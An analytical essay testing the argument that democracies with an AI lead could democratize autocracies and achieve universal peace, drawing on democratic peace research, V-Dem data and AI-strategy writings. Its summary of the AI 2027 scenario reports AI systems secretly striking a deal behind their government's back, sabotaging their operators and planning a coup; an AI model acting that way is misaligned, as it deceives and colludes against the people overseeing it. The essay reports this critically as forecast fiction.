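# Universal democratic peace through an AI-empowered democratic coalition

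## What the democratic peace is and what it leaves out

The democratic peace is the finding that established democracies have very rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other, although they go to war about as often as other states do. Political scientists have studied the pattern since the 1970s, and governments have cited it as a reason to promote democracy abroad. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that if democracies lead in advanced AI, they can draw or push other countries into democracy. If every state became a democracy and the pattern held, they would all be at peace with each other. This is the universal peace argument. No single author sets out all of it, but its last step always rests on the democratic peace.

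### Wars, democracies and dyads

Most studies count a conflict between states as a war once it has killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The threshold comes from the Correlates of War project, the standard catalogue of wars since 1816. Smaller clashes are classed as militarized interstate disputes, a wider category that includes everything from threats of force upwards. Wars are rare, so researchers who need more cases often study these disputes, or only those in which somebody died.

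Democracy is harder to define. Many studies use Polity, a dataset that scores each government from −10 to +10, and count states scoring about 6 or higher as democracies. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its criteria for an electoral democracy include free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and reasonable freedom for parties, media and civil society. Its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, also measures the rule of law and how well the legislature and courts can check the executive.

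Almost no nineteenth-century state would pass a test of universal suffrage, so work on that period uses looser tests. *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (Doyle 1983), the two-part article in which the political scientist Michael Doyle brought the finding to wide notice, counted a state as liberal if it was independent of outside control and had a market economy, legal rights for citizens and an elected legislature with real power. About 30 percent of men had to have the vote, or be able to gain it by, for example, paying a tax, and the regime had to have lasted at least three years.

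The unit of analysis in all this work is the dyad, a pair of states. France in the 1890s, for example, was a liberal republic on Doyle's list. It fought a colonial war in Madagascar in 1894 and 1895. In 1898, French and British expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, but the two governments settled the crisis without fighting, despite an intense colonial rivalry. France and Britain were a democratic dyad, and their restraint at Fashoda is part of the democratic peace. The war in Madagascar does not contradict the democratic peace, because only one side was a democracy.

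The finding therefore offers little reassurance to a democracy facing an autocracy. Doyle judged liberal states to be as aggressive and war-prone as any others toward nonliberal ones. The finding also does not cover civil wars, which are not fought between states. Doyle excluded them deliberately, arguing that two nations able to tolerate each other across a border might be the fiercest of enemies if they had to share a government. He also excluded covert action, such as the American campaign to destabilize Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile. A world of democracies at peace with each other, as these studies measure peace, could still have civil wars and foreign-backed coups.

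### How strong the evidence is

Doyle listed the liberal regimes of each period since the late eighteenth century and compared the list with a catalogue of international wars from 1816 to 1980. He found no war between two securely established liberal states. This is weaker evidence than it sounds for the early decades, because war between any two given states in any given year is improbable, as Doyle acknowledges, and there were few pairs of liberal states. His table has eight liberal regimes for 1800 to 1850, which makes at most 28 pairs, and three of the eight became liberal only in 1848 or 1849.

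He gave more weight to what liberal states did when a world war forced them to take sides. They ended up on the same side, and Italy even abandoned its alliance with Germany and Austria to join Britain and France in 1915. The counterexample usually raised is Finland, on which Britain declared war in 1941, but the two countries hardly fought and the deaths fell far short of 1,000 in battle.

The record is as clean as it is partly because of the definitions used. Peru and Ecuador fought each other when both were liberal, but Doyle set the case aside because the fighting came within one to three years of the change of regime, before liberal habits had had time to take hold. He may well be right, but excluding such cases means that the finding covers established democracies and is much weaker evidence of peace among new ones. This matters for any plan to create many democracies quickly.

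How to classify Imperial Germany is a more consequential judgment call. It had a parliament elected by all adult men and broadly respected the rule of law at home. Doyle classed it as nonliberal in foreign affairs because the emperor controlled the army and could dismiss the chancellor. If it were classed as a democracy, the First World War would be a very large exception to the democratic peace.

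Five years later, Levy (1988) reviewed the research in *Domestic Politics and War*. He reported that the number of wars between democracies over two centuries ranged from zero to less than a handful, depending on the definition of democracy. One common definition required only that a tenth of adults could vote. Levy concluded that the absence of such wars "comes as close as anything we have to an empirical law" in international relations, a remark that scholars have repeated ever since. He was equally firm that democracies had taken part in proportionately as many wars as other states. He added that nobody had yet rigorously tested the proposed explanations.

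Even a pattern this regular could have a cause other than democracy. Democracies tend to be rich and to trade with each other, and since 1945 many of them have been allies of the United States. Any of these factors might keep the peace. Researchers usually add them to a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. But there could still be a confounder that nobody thought to measure, meaning a factor that goes along with democracy and is the real reason for the peace.

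Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden confounder would have to be forty-seven times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of states to explain away the link between democracy and peace.

The method goes back to the argument over smoking in the 1950s. Smokers developed lung cancer at roughly nine times the rate of non-smokers, and sceptics suggested that some inherited trait might cause both the habit and the disease. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smoking itself were harmless, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. No one could point to anything of the kind. For pairs of states the same reasoning is easiest to follow with a hidden factor *U* that makes conflict more likely. If democracy had no effect of its own,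 then

$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{other dyads})}{P(U \mid \text{democratic dyads})} \;\ge\; \frac{P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{other dyads})}{P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{democratic dyads})}$$

To explain away the democratic peace, a hidden factor would have to be at least as unevenly spread between democratic dyads and other dyads as conflict is. With a ratio of forty-seven, a factor present in half of all other dyads could be present in at most about one in a hundred democratic dyads. Imai and Lo estimate that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

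This is a high bar for rival explanations, but forty-seven does not measure the size of democracy's effect or the odds that the effect is real. Even without a hidden common cause, the causal claim could be wrong. For example, peace might come first and allow democracy to take root.

The result is also less uniform across subsets of the data. Imai and Lo's supplement lists some ratios as infinite because the calculation divides by zero when democratic dyads had no conflict in the years covered. Under one coding of democracy, there is no observable relationship between democracy and deadly disputes in the 1980s. One rival factor, financial openness, did meet Cornfield's conditions in one test for the same decade.

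*Triangulating War* (2018) raises a different doubt, about which dyads produce the statistical result. It estimates a model of fatal disputes 19,856 times, leaving out one dyad each time, to see which omissions most weaken the estimated democratic peace effect. Only two of the ten most influential dyads were consistently democratic, one of them the United States and Canada. The most influential mixed dyads were long-running rivalries. The paper concludes that the effect may owe more to fighting in mixed and autocratic dyads than to anything special about democratic ones.

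This suggests that the statistical gap between pairs of democracies and other pairs of states would narrow if a few old rivalries ended, whatever the reason, but it doesn't reveal any war between democracies that earlier researchers had missed. As a description of the past two centuries, the democratic peace is about as secure as findings in this field get. Scholars still disagree about why it holds, and all the evidence comes from a world in which democracies lived alongside autocracies.

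### How much of the world it covers

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people, some 6 billion, live in the autocracies. Only 31 countries, with 7 percent of the world's population, qualify as liberal democracies. The United States dropped out of that group in 2025 for the first time in over fifty years, though it still counts as an electoral democracy.

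These totals depend on where the line between democracy and autocracy is drawn. V-Dem puts 21 countries in a grey zone near that line, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Population figures are even more sensitive, because a single large country can change them substantially. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, shows the number of people living in democracies falling from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. V-Dem now classes India, which has 1.4 billion people, as an electoral autocracy (a state that holds elections that fall short of the democratic standard).

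Since the democratic peace concerns pairs, the more useful count is of dyads, which follows from V-Dem's totals by simple arithmetic.

| Type of dyad | Number | Share of all dyads |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 3,741 | 23% |
| One democracy, one autocracy | 8,004 | 50% |
| Two autocracies | 4,186 | 26% |

Fewer than a quarter of the world's dyads are democratic, and the share stays between about 17 and 28 percent however grey-zone countries are classified. If only liberal democracies count, it falls to 3 percent. The table does not measure danger, because most dyads of any type are far apart and have little to fight about. It does show that more than three-quarters of all dyads would have to become democratic for the universal peace argument to hold. Half of all dyads are mixed pairs, to which the democratic peace finding does not apply.

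### Four ways to promote democracy

Outsiders who want another country to become democratic can set an example, offer inducements, apply coercion or impose democracy themselves. A roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomatic history and security, discusses a book by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky in which rising powers spread their type of regime through coercion, inducement and emulation. Schraeder (2003), in *The State of the Art in International Democracy Promotion*, ranks seven tools from least to most coercive, starting with diplomacy and foreign aid and ending with military intervention. Schraeder discusses the cases below.

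| Way | What the outsider does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Nothing directed at the country, which copies what it sees elsewhere | "National conferences" on a new political order, an idea that spread between African countries |
| Inducement | Offers a benefit in return for reform | The European Union's democratic conditions for membership |
| Coercion | Threatens or inflicts costs until the government reforms | Sanctions against apartheid South Africa |
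| Imposition | Removes the government or dictates new institutions | Germany and Japan after 1945 |

Change is voluntary when a country follows an example and imposed when it is under occupation. The middle two can be either, and a policy's label doesn't reliably show which.

Aid offered on the condition that a government hold free elections can be an inducement or a threat, even on identical terms, depending on how badly the country needs the aid and whether it can get it from anyone else. If the government can refuse and be no worse off than before, the offer is an inducement. If the aid already pays for half the country's hospitals and the donor adds the condition later, refusing would do serious harm, so the offer works as a threat.

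Foreign coercion can also support democratization from within, meaning democratization driven by a country's own people or elites, as it did in South Africa. The sanctions were meant to hurt, and they did, but most South Africans, above all the black majority, wanted apartheid to end, and South Africans negotiated what replaced it. Schraeder attributes the sanctions' success to that support inside the country, backing from the region, and a basis in international law.

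Schraeder reports that policymakers in rich democracies tend to like conditions and sanctions as a middle option between talk and force, while people who doubt that anyone can or should force democracy on a country object to them as well as to invasion.

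## The argument from a democratic AI lead to universal peace, premise by premise

Written out in full, the universal peace argument has six premises:

1. Democracies gain an AI lead, which means that they are some months or years ahead of their rivals in the capability and use of AI.
2. The lead gives them leverage over autocracies: the power to change what another government does by offering benefits or threatening costs.
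3. Leverage, helped by free information, turns autocracies into democracies.
4. The new democracies last.
5. The states that lead in AI stay democratic themselves.
6. Democracies keep the peace with each other even when every state is a democracy.

If all six premises are true, the result is peace among all states, perhaps secured by some kind of federation. The writers who come closest to this argument focus mostly on the AI lead and what democracies could do with it, and say much less about whether new democracies would last. The peace they describe usually comes from superior force or a bargain, and the democratic peace plays little part in it.

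### Early versions, 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race to build it. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main reason is that if China got there first, the outcome might be a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Aschenbrenner said that the survival of the Chinese Communist Party was also at stake. These claims explain why democracies would want an AI lead, but not how an outclassed autocracy would become a democracy.

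Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a mechanism in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is about the years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he describes as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

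The essay's section on peace and governance describes a strategy that Amodei calls an "entente". A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition uses the resulting lead to achieve military superiority. It also offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a growing number of countries, in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same offer than competing with a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union broke up and democracies had the upper hand. The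 physicist Max Tegmark quotes this passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack the strategy as a race that both sides would lose, because nobody knows how to control the AI they would be racing to build.

The adversaries in this passage agree only to stop competing with democracies, so an autocrat could accept those terms and stay in power. Autocrats in the smaller countries could do the same, because those countries have to support a strategy of promoting democracy but don't explicitly have to become democracies.

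In this argument, AI promotes democracy mainly through information. In passages reproduced in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (North, 2025), Amodei suggests that democracies could use better AI to counter autocratic propaganda and perhaps to open channels that autocracies can't block. He sees "a good chance" that information authoritarian rulers can't censor will undermine their rule. He also believes that humanity was already heading towards democracy, at least as a statistical tendency, and that AI could get it there sooner.

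Amodei writes that everything in the essay could easily be wrong. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He also recalls that American policymakers once wrongly expected trade to liberalize China. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) quotes these doubts but bases a much more definite plan on the essay.

Anders Corr, who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, applies the strategy to China in two stages. The coalition would first give China AI-enhanced goods and services on condition that it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens who had learned about the benefits of democracy would build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr thinks the coalition might also be able to buy democratic reforms directly,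 or that Beijing might lift its censorship voluntarily in return for the benefits. Amodei wrote that democracies "may be able to" turn their superiority into a durable advantage, but Corr's summary calls the advantage permanent. The plan assumes that democracies hold a monopoly on the most powerful AI and that this AI becomes almost unimaginably capable.

The order of the two stages creates a problem. Corr has published the plan, so Chinese leaders can see that an assault on their censorship would follow the goods and services, which gives them good reason to refuse the offer. They might still accept, but only if they valued the benefits more than their hold on power. Alternatively, the coalition might get past the censors without the leaders' consent. The goods and services would then bring some years of peace but contribute little to democratization.

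*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the only one of these works whose scenario reaches a world government. In one of its two endings, the leading American developer slows down long enough to make its AI trustworthy, then pulls ahead of its Chinese rival because it has five times as much computing power. A treaty ends the arms race in 2028. The Chinese AI has already agreed, without its government's knowledge, to let the American AI do more or less what it wants on Earth in exchange for resources in space.

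Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. Similar events follow in other countries. States then join a "highly-federalized world government" under the United Nations name but obviously under American control.

The story's outline closely matches the universal peace argument, but its details fit much less well. The protests look like democratization from within, but the superintelligent AIs on both sides of the Pacific have been planning the coup for years. Since one of them works for the United States, this is closer to imposed democratization.

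Peace also comes before democracy. The 2028 treaty requires the United States and China to replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. China is still an autocracy then, so the democratic peace can't explain the peace between them.

The story also leaves open whether the United States stays democratic. A committee of technology executives and government officials controls the American AI, and the scenario describes one future in which the committee gives up its power and another in which it keeps it. The text is explicitly labeled a forecast, not a recommendation. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by one of the scenario's co-authors, presents a later proposal that depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China and treats the Chinese government as a partner.

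### From promoting democracy to rejecting AI repression

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) puts more emphasis on danger than his earlier writing on the subject. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. Drones could follow every citizen, and a surveillance system could read a whole country's communications and find disloyal groups before they grew. To prevent this, he proposes an international taboo on the worst uses of powerful AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

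He then considers what he calls "an even stronger version" of this position, that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable with the industrial revolution. This is the closest Amodei comes in his writing on the subject to saying that all states must become democracies, although he presents it only as a possibility.

The comparison with feudalism is weaker than it looks, because feudalism became unworkable, whereas Amodei fears that AI-enabled autocracy would work too well. He expects such regimes to be very difficult to overthrow, so people might be unable to reject them even if they had every moral reason to. His reasoning therefore implies that democratization is less likely once an autocracy has powerful AI. The coalition would have to keep such AI from autocrats, or bring about political change before they had it.

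The essay's practical advice is more modest. It recommends selling no chips, chip-making tools or datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party, and giving democracies AI to defend themselves and to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition that achieved predominance in powerful AI could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. Amodei also ranks democracies competitive in AI second on his list of possible threats, after the Chinese Communist Party, because the new tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards. He therefore treats premise 5, that the leading states stay democratic, as something they have to work for.

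Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and says that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten export controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models. In the paper's good scenario, the lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, so the coalition grows. A larger coalition means a bigger market for American AI and more influence over global norms, which strengthens the lead.

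Anthropic expects this to give the United States leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also expects the American advantage to deter aggression. Changing China's form of government is not among the listed aims. Autocracies still exist in the good scenario, and a narrow group of them keeps buying Chinese AI. Anthropic also warns against thinking of the competition as a race with a finish line and expects an ongoing contest, which is hard to reconcile with an "eternal 1991".

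A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the coalition's terms of membership. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other against attacks that use AI, and spread AI's economic benefits. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but prepared to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If that proved impossible, the democracies would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remained committed to repression.

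The standard here is the rejection of AI-powered repression, with safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, limits on the bulk analysis of personal data, and a right to AI advice for people facing government action. They do not include free elections. Amodei writes that it is important for the world's most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression".

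This is a change from 2024, when states had to support promoting democracy to receive the benefits. It probably makes the coalition easier to build. Suppose a monarchy with no elected parliament agreed to give up AI surveillance of dissidents, accepted inspections, and kept its promise. Under the 2026 terms it might well qualify for membership, and its people would be safer than before. V-Dem would still count it as an autocracy, and the democratic peace finding would still not apply to its relations with other members. Some of the safeguards, such as making autonomous weapons subject to courts and legislation, would be awkward for an autocrat and might push the country towards democracy. But even if every state joined, dozens of them could still be autocracies. Any peace among the members would then have to come from mutual defence, shared interests or fear of expulsion.

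### Commercial interests

Anthropic, which sells access to its AI models, would benefit from several of the policies that it and Amodei recommend. Chip controls and measures against copying would hold back its Chinese competitors, and promoting American AI abroad would enlarge its market. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits. Aschenbrenner also has an interest. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (The New Atlantis) notes that he launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside his essays.

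Amodei is aware of the problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because he didn't want to look like a propagandist. Not all of his proposals are obviously good for business. In the June 2026 essay, he calls for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models and for government power to block the release of dangerous ones, although a large company can usually bear such rules more easily than a small one. In September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down, whereas the entente of 2024 involved scaling up quickly.

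Anthropic's commercial interest matters most for the claims that democracies must lead in AI and that a lead would be extremely valuable. That interest doesn't make the claims false, but they need support from people with nothing to gain from them. It matters less for the premises about whether new democracies survive and whether democracies fight each other, because Anthropic has no special stake in either.

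### A strong and a weak conclusion

The argument's strong conclusion, universal peace, depends on all six premises. Its weak conclusion is that democracies with an AI lead can defend themselves and contain their rivals. To do this, they need the lead, enough military strength to deter an attack, and their own democratic institutions, without which they would have little left to defend. The weak conclusion does not depend on the democratic peace or on any autocracy changing its form of government.

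Anthropic's paper and Amodei's 2026 essays argue mostly for the weak conclusion, though they express hope for more. Evidence for the weak conclusion does not support the strong one. If a two-year AI lead would deter China from attacking Taiwan, that would matter a great deal, but China and Taiwan would still be a mixed dyad, and their peace would last only as long as the deterrent did. Autocracies could also keep fighting each other unless the coalition decided to stop them.

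Even if most autocracies never changed, each successful transition to democracy would still add to the number of pairs of countries that are unlikely to go to war. The 87 democracies in V-Dem's count form 3,741 pairs. If ten autocracies became democracies, there would be 4,656 democratic pairs, and their share of all pairs of countries would rise from 23 to 29 percent. The finding covers only established democracies, though, and the new ones would take some years to count as established.

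At the other extreme, if every state but one became a democracy, only 178 of 15,931 dyads, or about 1 percent, would still be mixed. But if the exception were China, that 1 percent would include China's relations with the United States, Taiwan, Japan and India, the relations the strategy is chiefly meant to make safe.

### How the probabilities combine

An argument that depends on several premises is less certain than any one of them. Suppose that each of the first five premises has a 70 percent chance of being true, a number chosen only for illustration. If they are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all five are true is

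$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

or about 17 percent. Adding the sixth premise at 70 percent brings it down to about 12 percent. For an even chance of getting through the first five, each would need a probability of about 87 percent. A reader could find every step of the argument plausible and still have good reason to bet against the conclusion.

However, the premises are not independent. A lead of two years would probably give democracies more leverage than a lead of three months, so whatever lengthens the lead also makes premise 2 more likely. New democracies would have a better chance of lasting if the coalition that helped them were still rich, united and democratic. If the premises tend to be true together, the chance that all of them are true is higher than 17 percent. If all five were always true or false together, it would be 70 percent.

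Other connections between the premises lower the combined probability. An overwhelming lead might put enormous power in the hands of a few companies and officials, as happens in *AI 2027*, making the leading states less likely to stay democratic. If they did not, they might lose interest in promoting democracy abroad, or promote only governments that obeyed them. In principle, such dependence could reduce the combined probability to zero, even with each of the five premises at 70 percent. Each premise would have a 30 percent chance of failing, and since these chances add up to 150 percent, at least one premise could fail in every possible case.

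The way to deal with this is to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Writing $A_1$ for the first premise, $A_2$ for the second and so on, the rule is

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_5) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_5 \mid A_1, \dots, A_4)$$

The probability that all five premises are true is the product of each premise's probability given the earlier ones, whether or not the premises are independent. Someone who puts each of these probabilities at 70 percent is committed to about 17 percent for all five. These conditional probabilities are harder to estimate than unconditional ones because each concerns a more specific situation. For premise 5, for example, the question is how likely the United States is to stay democratic after it has gained a large AI lead and used it to transform other countries' governments. Its record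 in ordinary times might be a poor guide.

Premise 3 combines many claims, because the strong conclusion requires every autocracy to become a democracy. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies. If each had a 95 percent chance of making the transition, and their fates were independent, the chance that all 92 would make it would be below 1 percent. But countries influence each other, and a change of regime in Beijing could affect many governments at once, so the true figure could be much higher, though it could hardly be as high as 95 percent.

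Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also be misleading. Almost any plan looks unlikely to succeed if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a probability somewhat below one, and the number of steps is partly arbitrary. Premises 1 and 2, for instance, could reasonably be a single step, since a lead that gave no leverage would hardly count as a lead. A low result also applies only to this route, and states might reach general peace in another way, such as a treaty between governments that remained very different from each other.

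## How an AI lead would become leverage over autocracies

An AI lead would change an autocracy only if the coalition used it to threaten or offer something. The coalition could deny the autocracy chips, use military superiority to pressure it, or offer it a share of AI's benefits.

Export controls on chips mainly protect the lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But the controls have gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also reportedly train models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls do not prevent this because US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

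Denying chips to an autocracy gives the coalition leverage only if the autocracy can end the denial by changing its behavior. If the coalition would refuse to sell chips to China whatever Beijing did, the controls might preserve the lead for years without giving Chinese leaders any reason to change their policies. Amodei's coalition would eventually open to any country that met its standards. In its paper, Anthropic calls for tighter controls but doesn't name any reform that would lead to their removal.

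An AI lead could give the coalition enormous military superiority. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. But superior forces are better at preventing an attack than at changing a government. A coalition that wants to protect Taiwan can wait and respond if China attacks, but one that wants free elections in China has to convince Beijing that it would start a war over how China governs itself. The United States has been vastly stronger than North Korea for decades without getting it to hold a free election.

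The benefits are easier to offer, but they give the coalition leverage only to the extent that a ruler cannot get them elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been on average four months behind the best closed ones. An autocrat who turned the coalition down could have much of the same technology a few months later. But running those models for a whole country takes a lot of chips, which the coalition could still withhold.

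### How large the lead is in late 2026

Most careful estimates measure the lead in months. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the capability of each model on a single scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

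The estimated American lead also depends on whether it is measured from past results or from projections. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), examines Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. American models had reached Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The analysis also projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. The projection is less certain because it assumes that past trends continue, but it is more relevant to leverage because it better reflects how long the coalition would have something that China lacked.

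The backward-looking gap was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of that index's weight. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for general capability.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the performance gap as effectively closed, with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Such figures are hard to convert into time or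 power, because the last few points on a test scored out of 100 can take far more improvement than the same number in the middle.

The trend may have since reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Public models also don't fully show what the leading companies have. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in the summer. A reasonable estimate of the lead in general capability is four months to a year, well short of the three years in Amodei's comparison.

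### Whether a lead of months is enough

All these figures compare models. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, components, factories and trained engineers as well as AI. Bauschard judges a gap by whether it changes what one side can do to the other. A country that could break into its rival's weapons systems would have a serious advantage if the rival could neither detect nor repair the damage, whichever of them led on a general leaderboard.

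This is a good objection to treating a benchmark lead as military dominance. It is less damaging to the claim that a lead gives some leverage, because a coalition could bargain with a new medicine or a strong cyberdefence even if it was behind in robotics. The objection does mean the coalition has to say what it is offering or threatening, because "leading in AI" is not specific enough.

The usual reply to doubts about a small lead is that AI could make it larger. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that models will increasingly help to build their successors. Even if the lead stayed the same in months, it would matter more as progress sped up. scaling01 reports that the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country seven months ahead can automate tasks

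$$2^{7/4} \approx 3.4$$

times as long as its rival can. If AI research by AI cut the doubling time to two months, the same seven months would mean tasks about 11 times as long.

The country that is behind would also have AI researchers, and catching up is easier when someone else has shown what works. The evidence so far is mixed. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, while the trends on Epoch's index show no point at which China catches up. A lead might compound, but it would be risky to base foreign policy on the assumption that it will.

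Political change takes much longer. Spain, one of the quicker cases, held a free election 19 months after its dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, and adopted a constitution 18 months after that. South Africa held its first election open to all races more than four years after releasing Nelson Mandela. Poland applied to join the European Union in 1994 and joined ten years later. Doyle's three-year minimum for a liberal regime would come on top of that.

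Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would probably run out before a typical transition was complete. The coalition would need to keep extending the lead, or turn it early on into something more lasting, such as membership of an organisation that a country would not want to leave.

### The ruler's choice

Suppose the coalition makes a demand, promises a benefit for meeting it and threatens a penalty for refusing. A ruler who cares about staying in power should accept if

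$$cB + sP > L$$

Here *B* is the benefit of joining and *P* is the penalty for refusing, both measured by what they are worth to the ruler. *c*, the credibility of the promise, is the chance that the coalition delivers the benefit, and *s* is the chance that it imposes the penalty. *L* is how bad losing power would be for the ruler, multiplied by the chance that meeting the demand leads to it.

Put the cost of losing power at 100, in arbitrary units. The coalition offers benefits worth 40, and the ruler thinks there is a 50 percent chance of getting them. It threatens a penalty of 50, and the ruler thinks there is a 40 percent chance of suffering it. The offer and the threat together are worth

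$$0.5 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 50 = 40$$

| Demand | Chance that compliance costs the ruler power | *L* | Offer and threat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit AI weapons | 10% | 10 | 40 | Accept |
| Hold free elections | 80% | 80 | 40 | Refuse |

The terms are identical in both rows. The ruler accepts limits on weapons because they leave the police, the courts and the ruling party in place, while free elections threaten all of these. A promise to give up AI surveillance of dissidents, which Amodei's 2026 terms would require, would presumably threaten the ruler more than limits on weapons but less than free elections.

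The example overstates the coalition's leverage, because a ruler who lost the election would not be in office to enjoy the benefits. If the ruler counts them only in the 20 percent of cases where the government survives, the offer and threat are worth 24 instead of 40. Even if both were certain to be carried out, they would be worth 58, still well below 80.

It might take fewer resources to make losing power less frightening. If an amnesty and a protected role in public life reduced the harm of losing power from 100 to 25, *L* for free elections would fall to 20, and the original offer would be enough. South Africa's white leaders accepted majority rule on terms that gave their party seats in the first cabinet and made F. W. de Klerk, the last apartheid president, a deputy president. Such guarantees are harder to arrange for the Chinese Communist Party because so many of its officials have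 something to lose.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real ruler, so the inequality can't predict whether a particular government will accept. But it shows why success in arms control is weak evidence that the same methods would bring democracy.

### EU membership, aid and sanctions

The most successful offer of this kind has been membership of the European Union. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier proposed a very similar rule for Central and Eastern Europe: a government adopts the EU's rules if the rewards outweigh what it would lose at home. They found that the EU's democratic conditions made little difference in the front-runners, which were democratizing anyway, and failed with governments that depended on undemocratic methods to stay in power.

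Slovakia is the clearest case. In 1997 EU leaders left it out of the first group of accession talks with former communist countries because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents and the country's institutions. Mečiar did not change course, but he lost power after an election in 1998. The next government met the conditions and took Slovakia into the EU in 2004.

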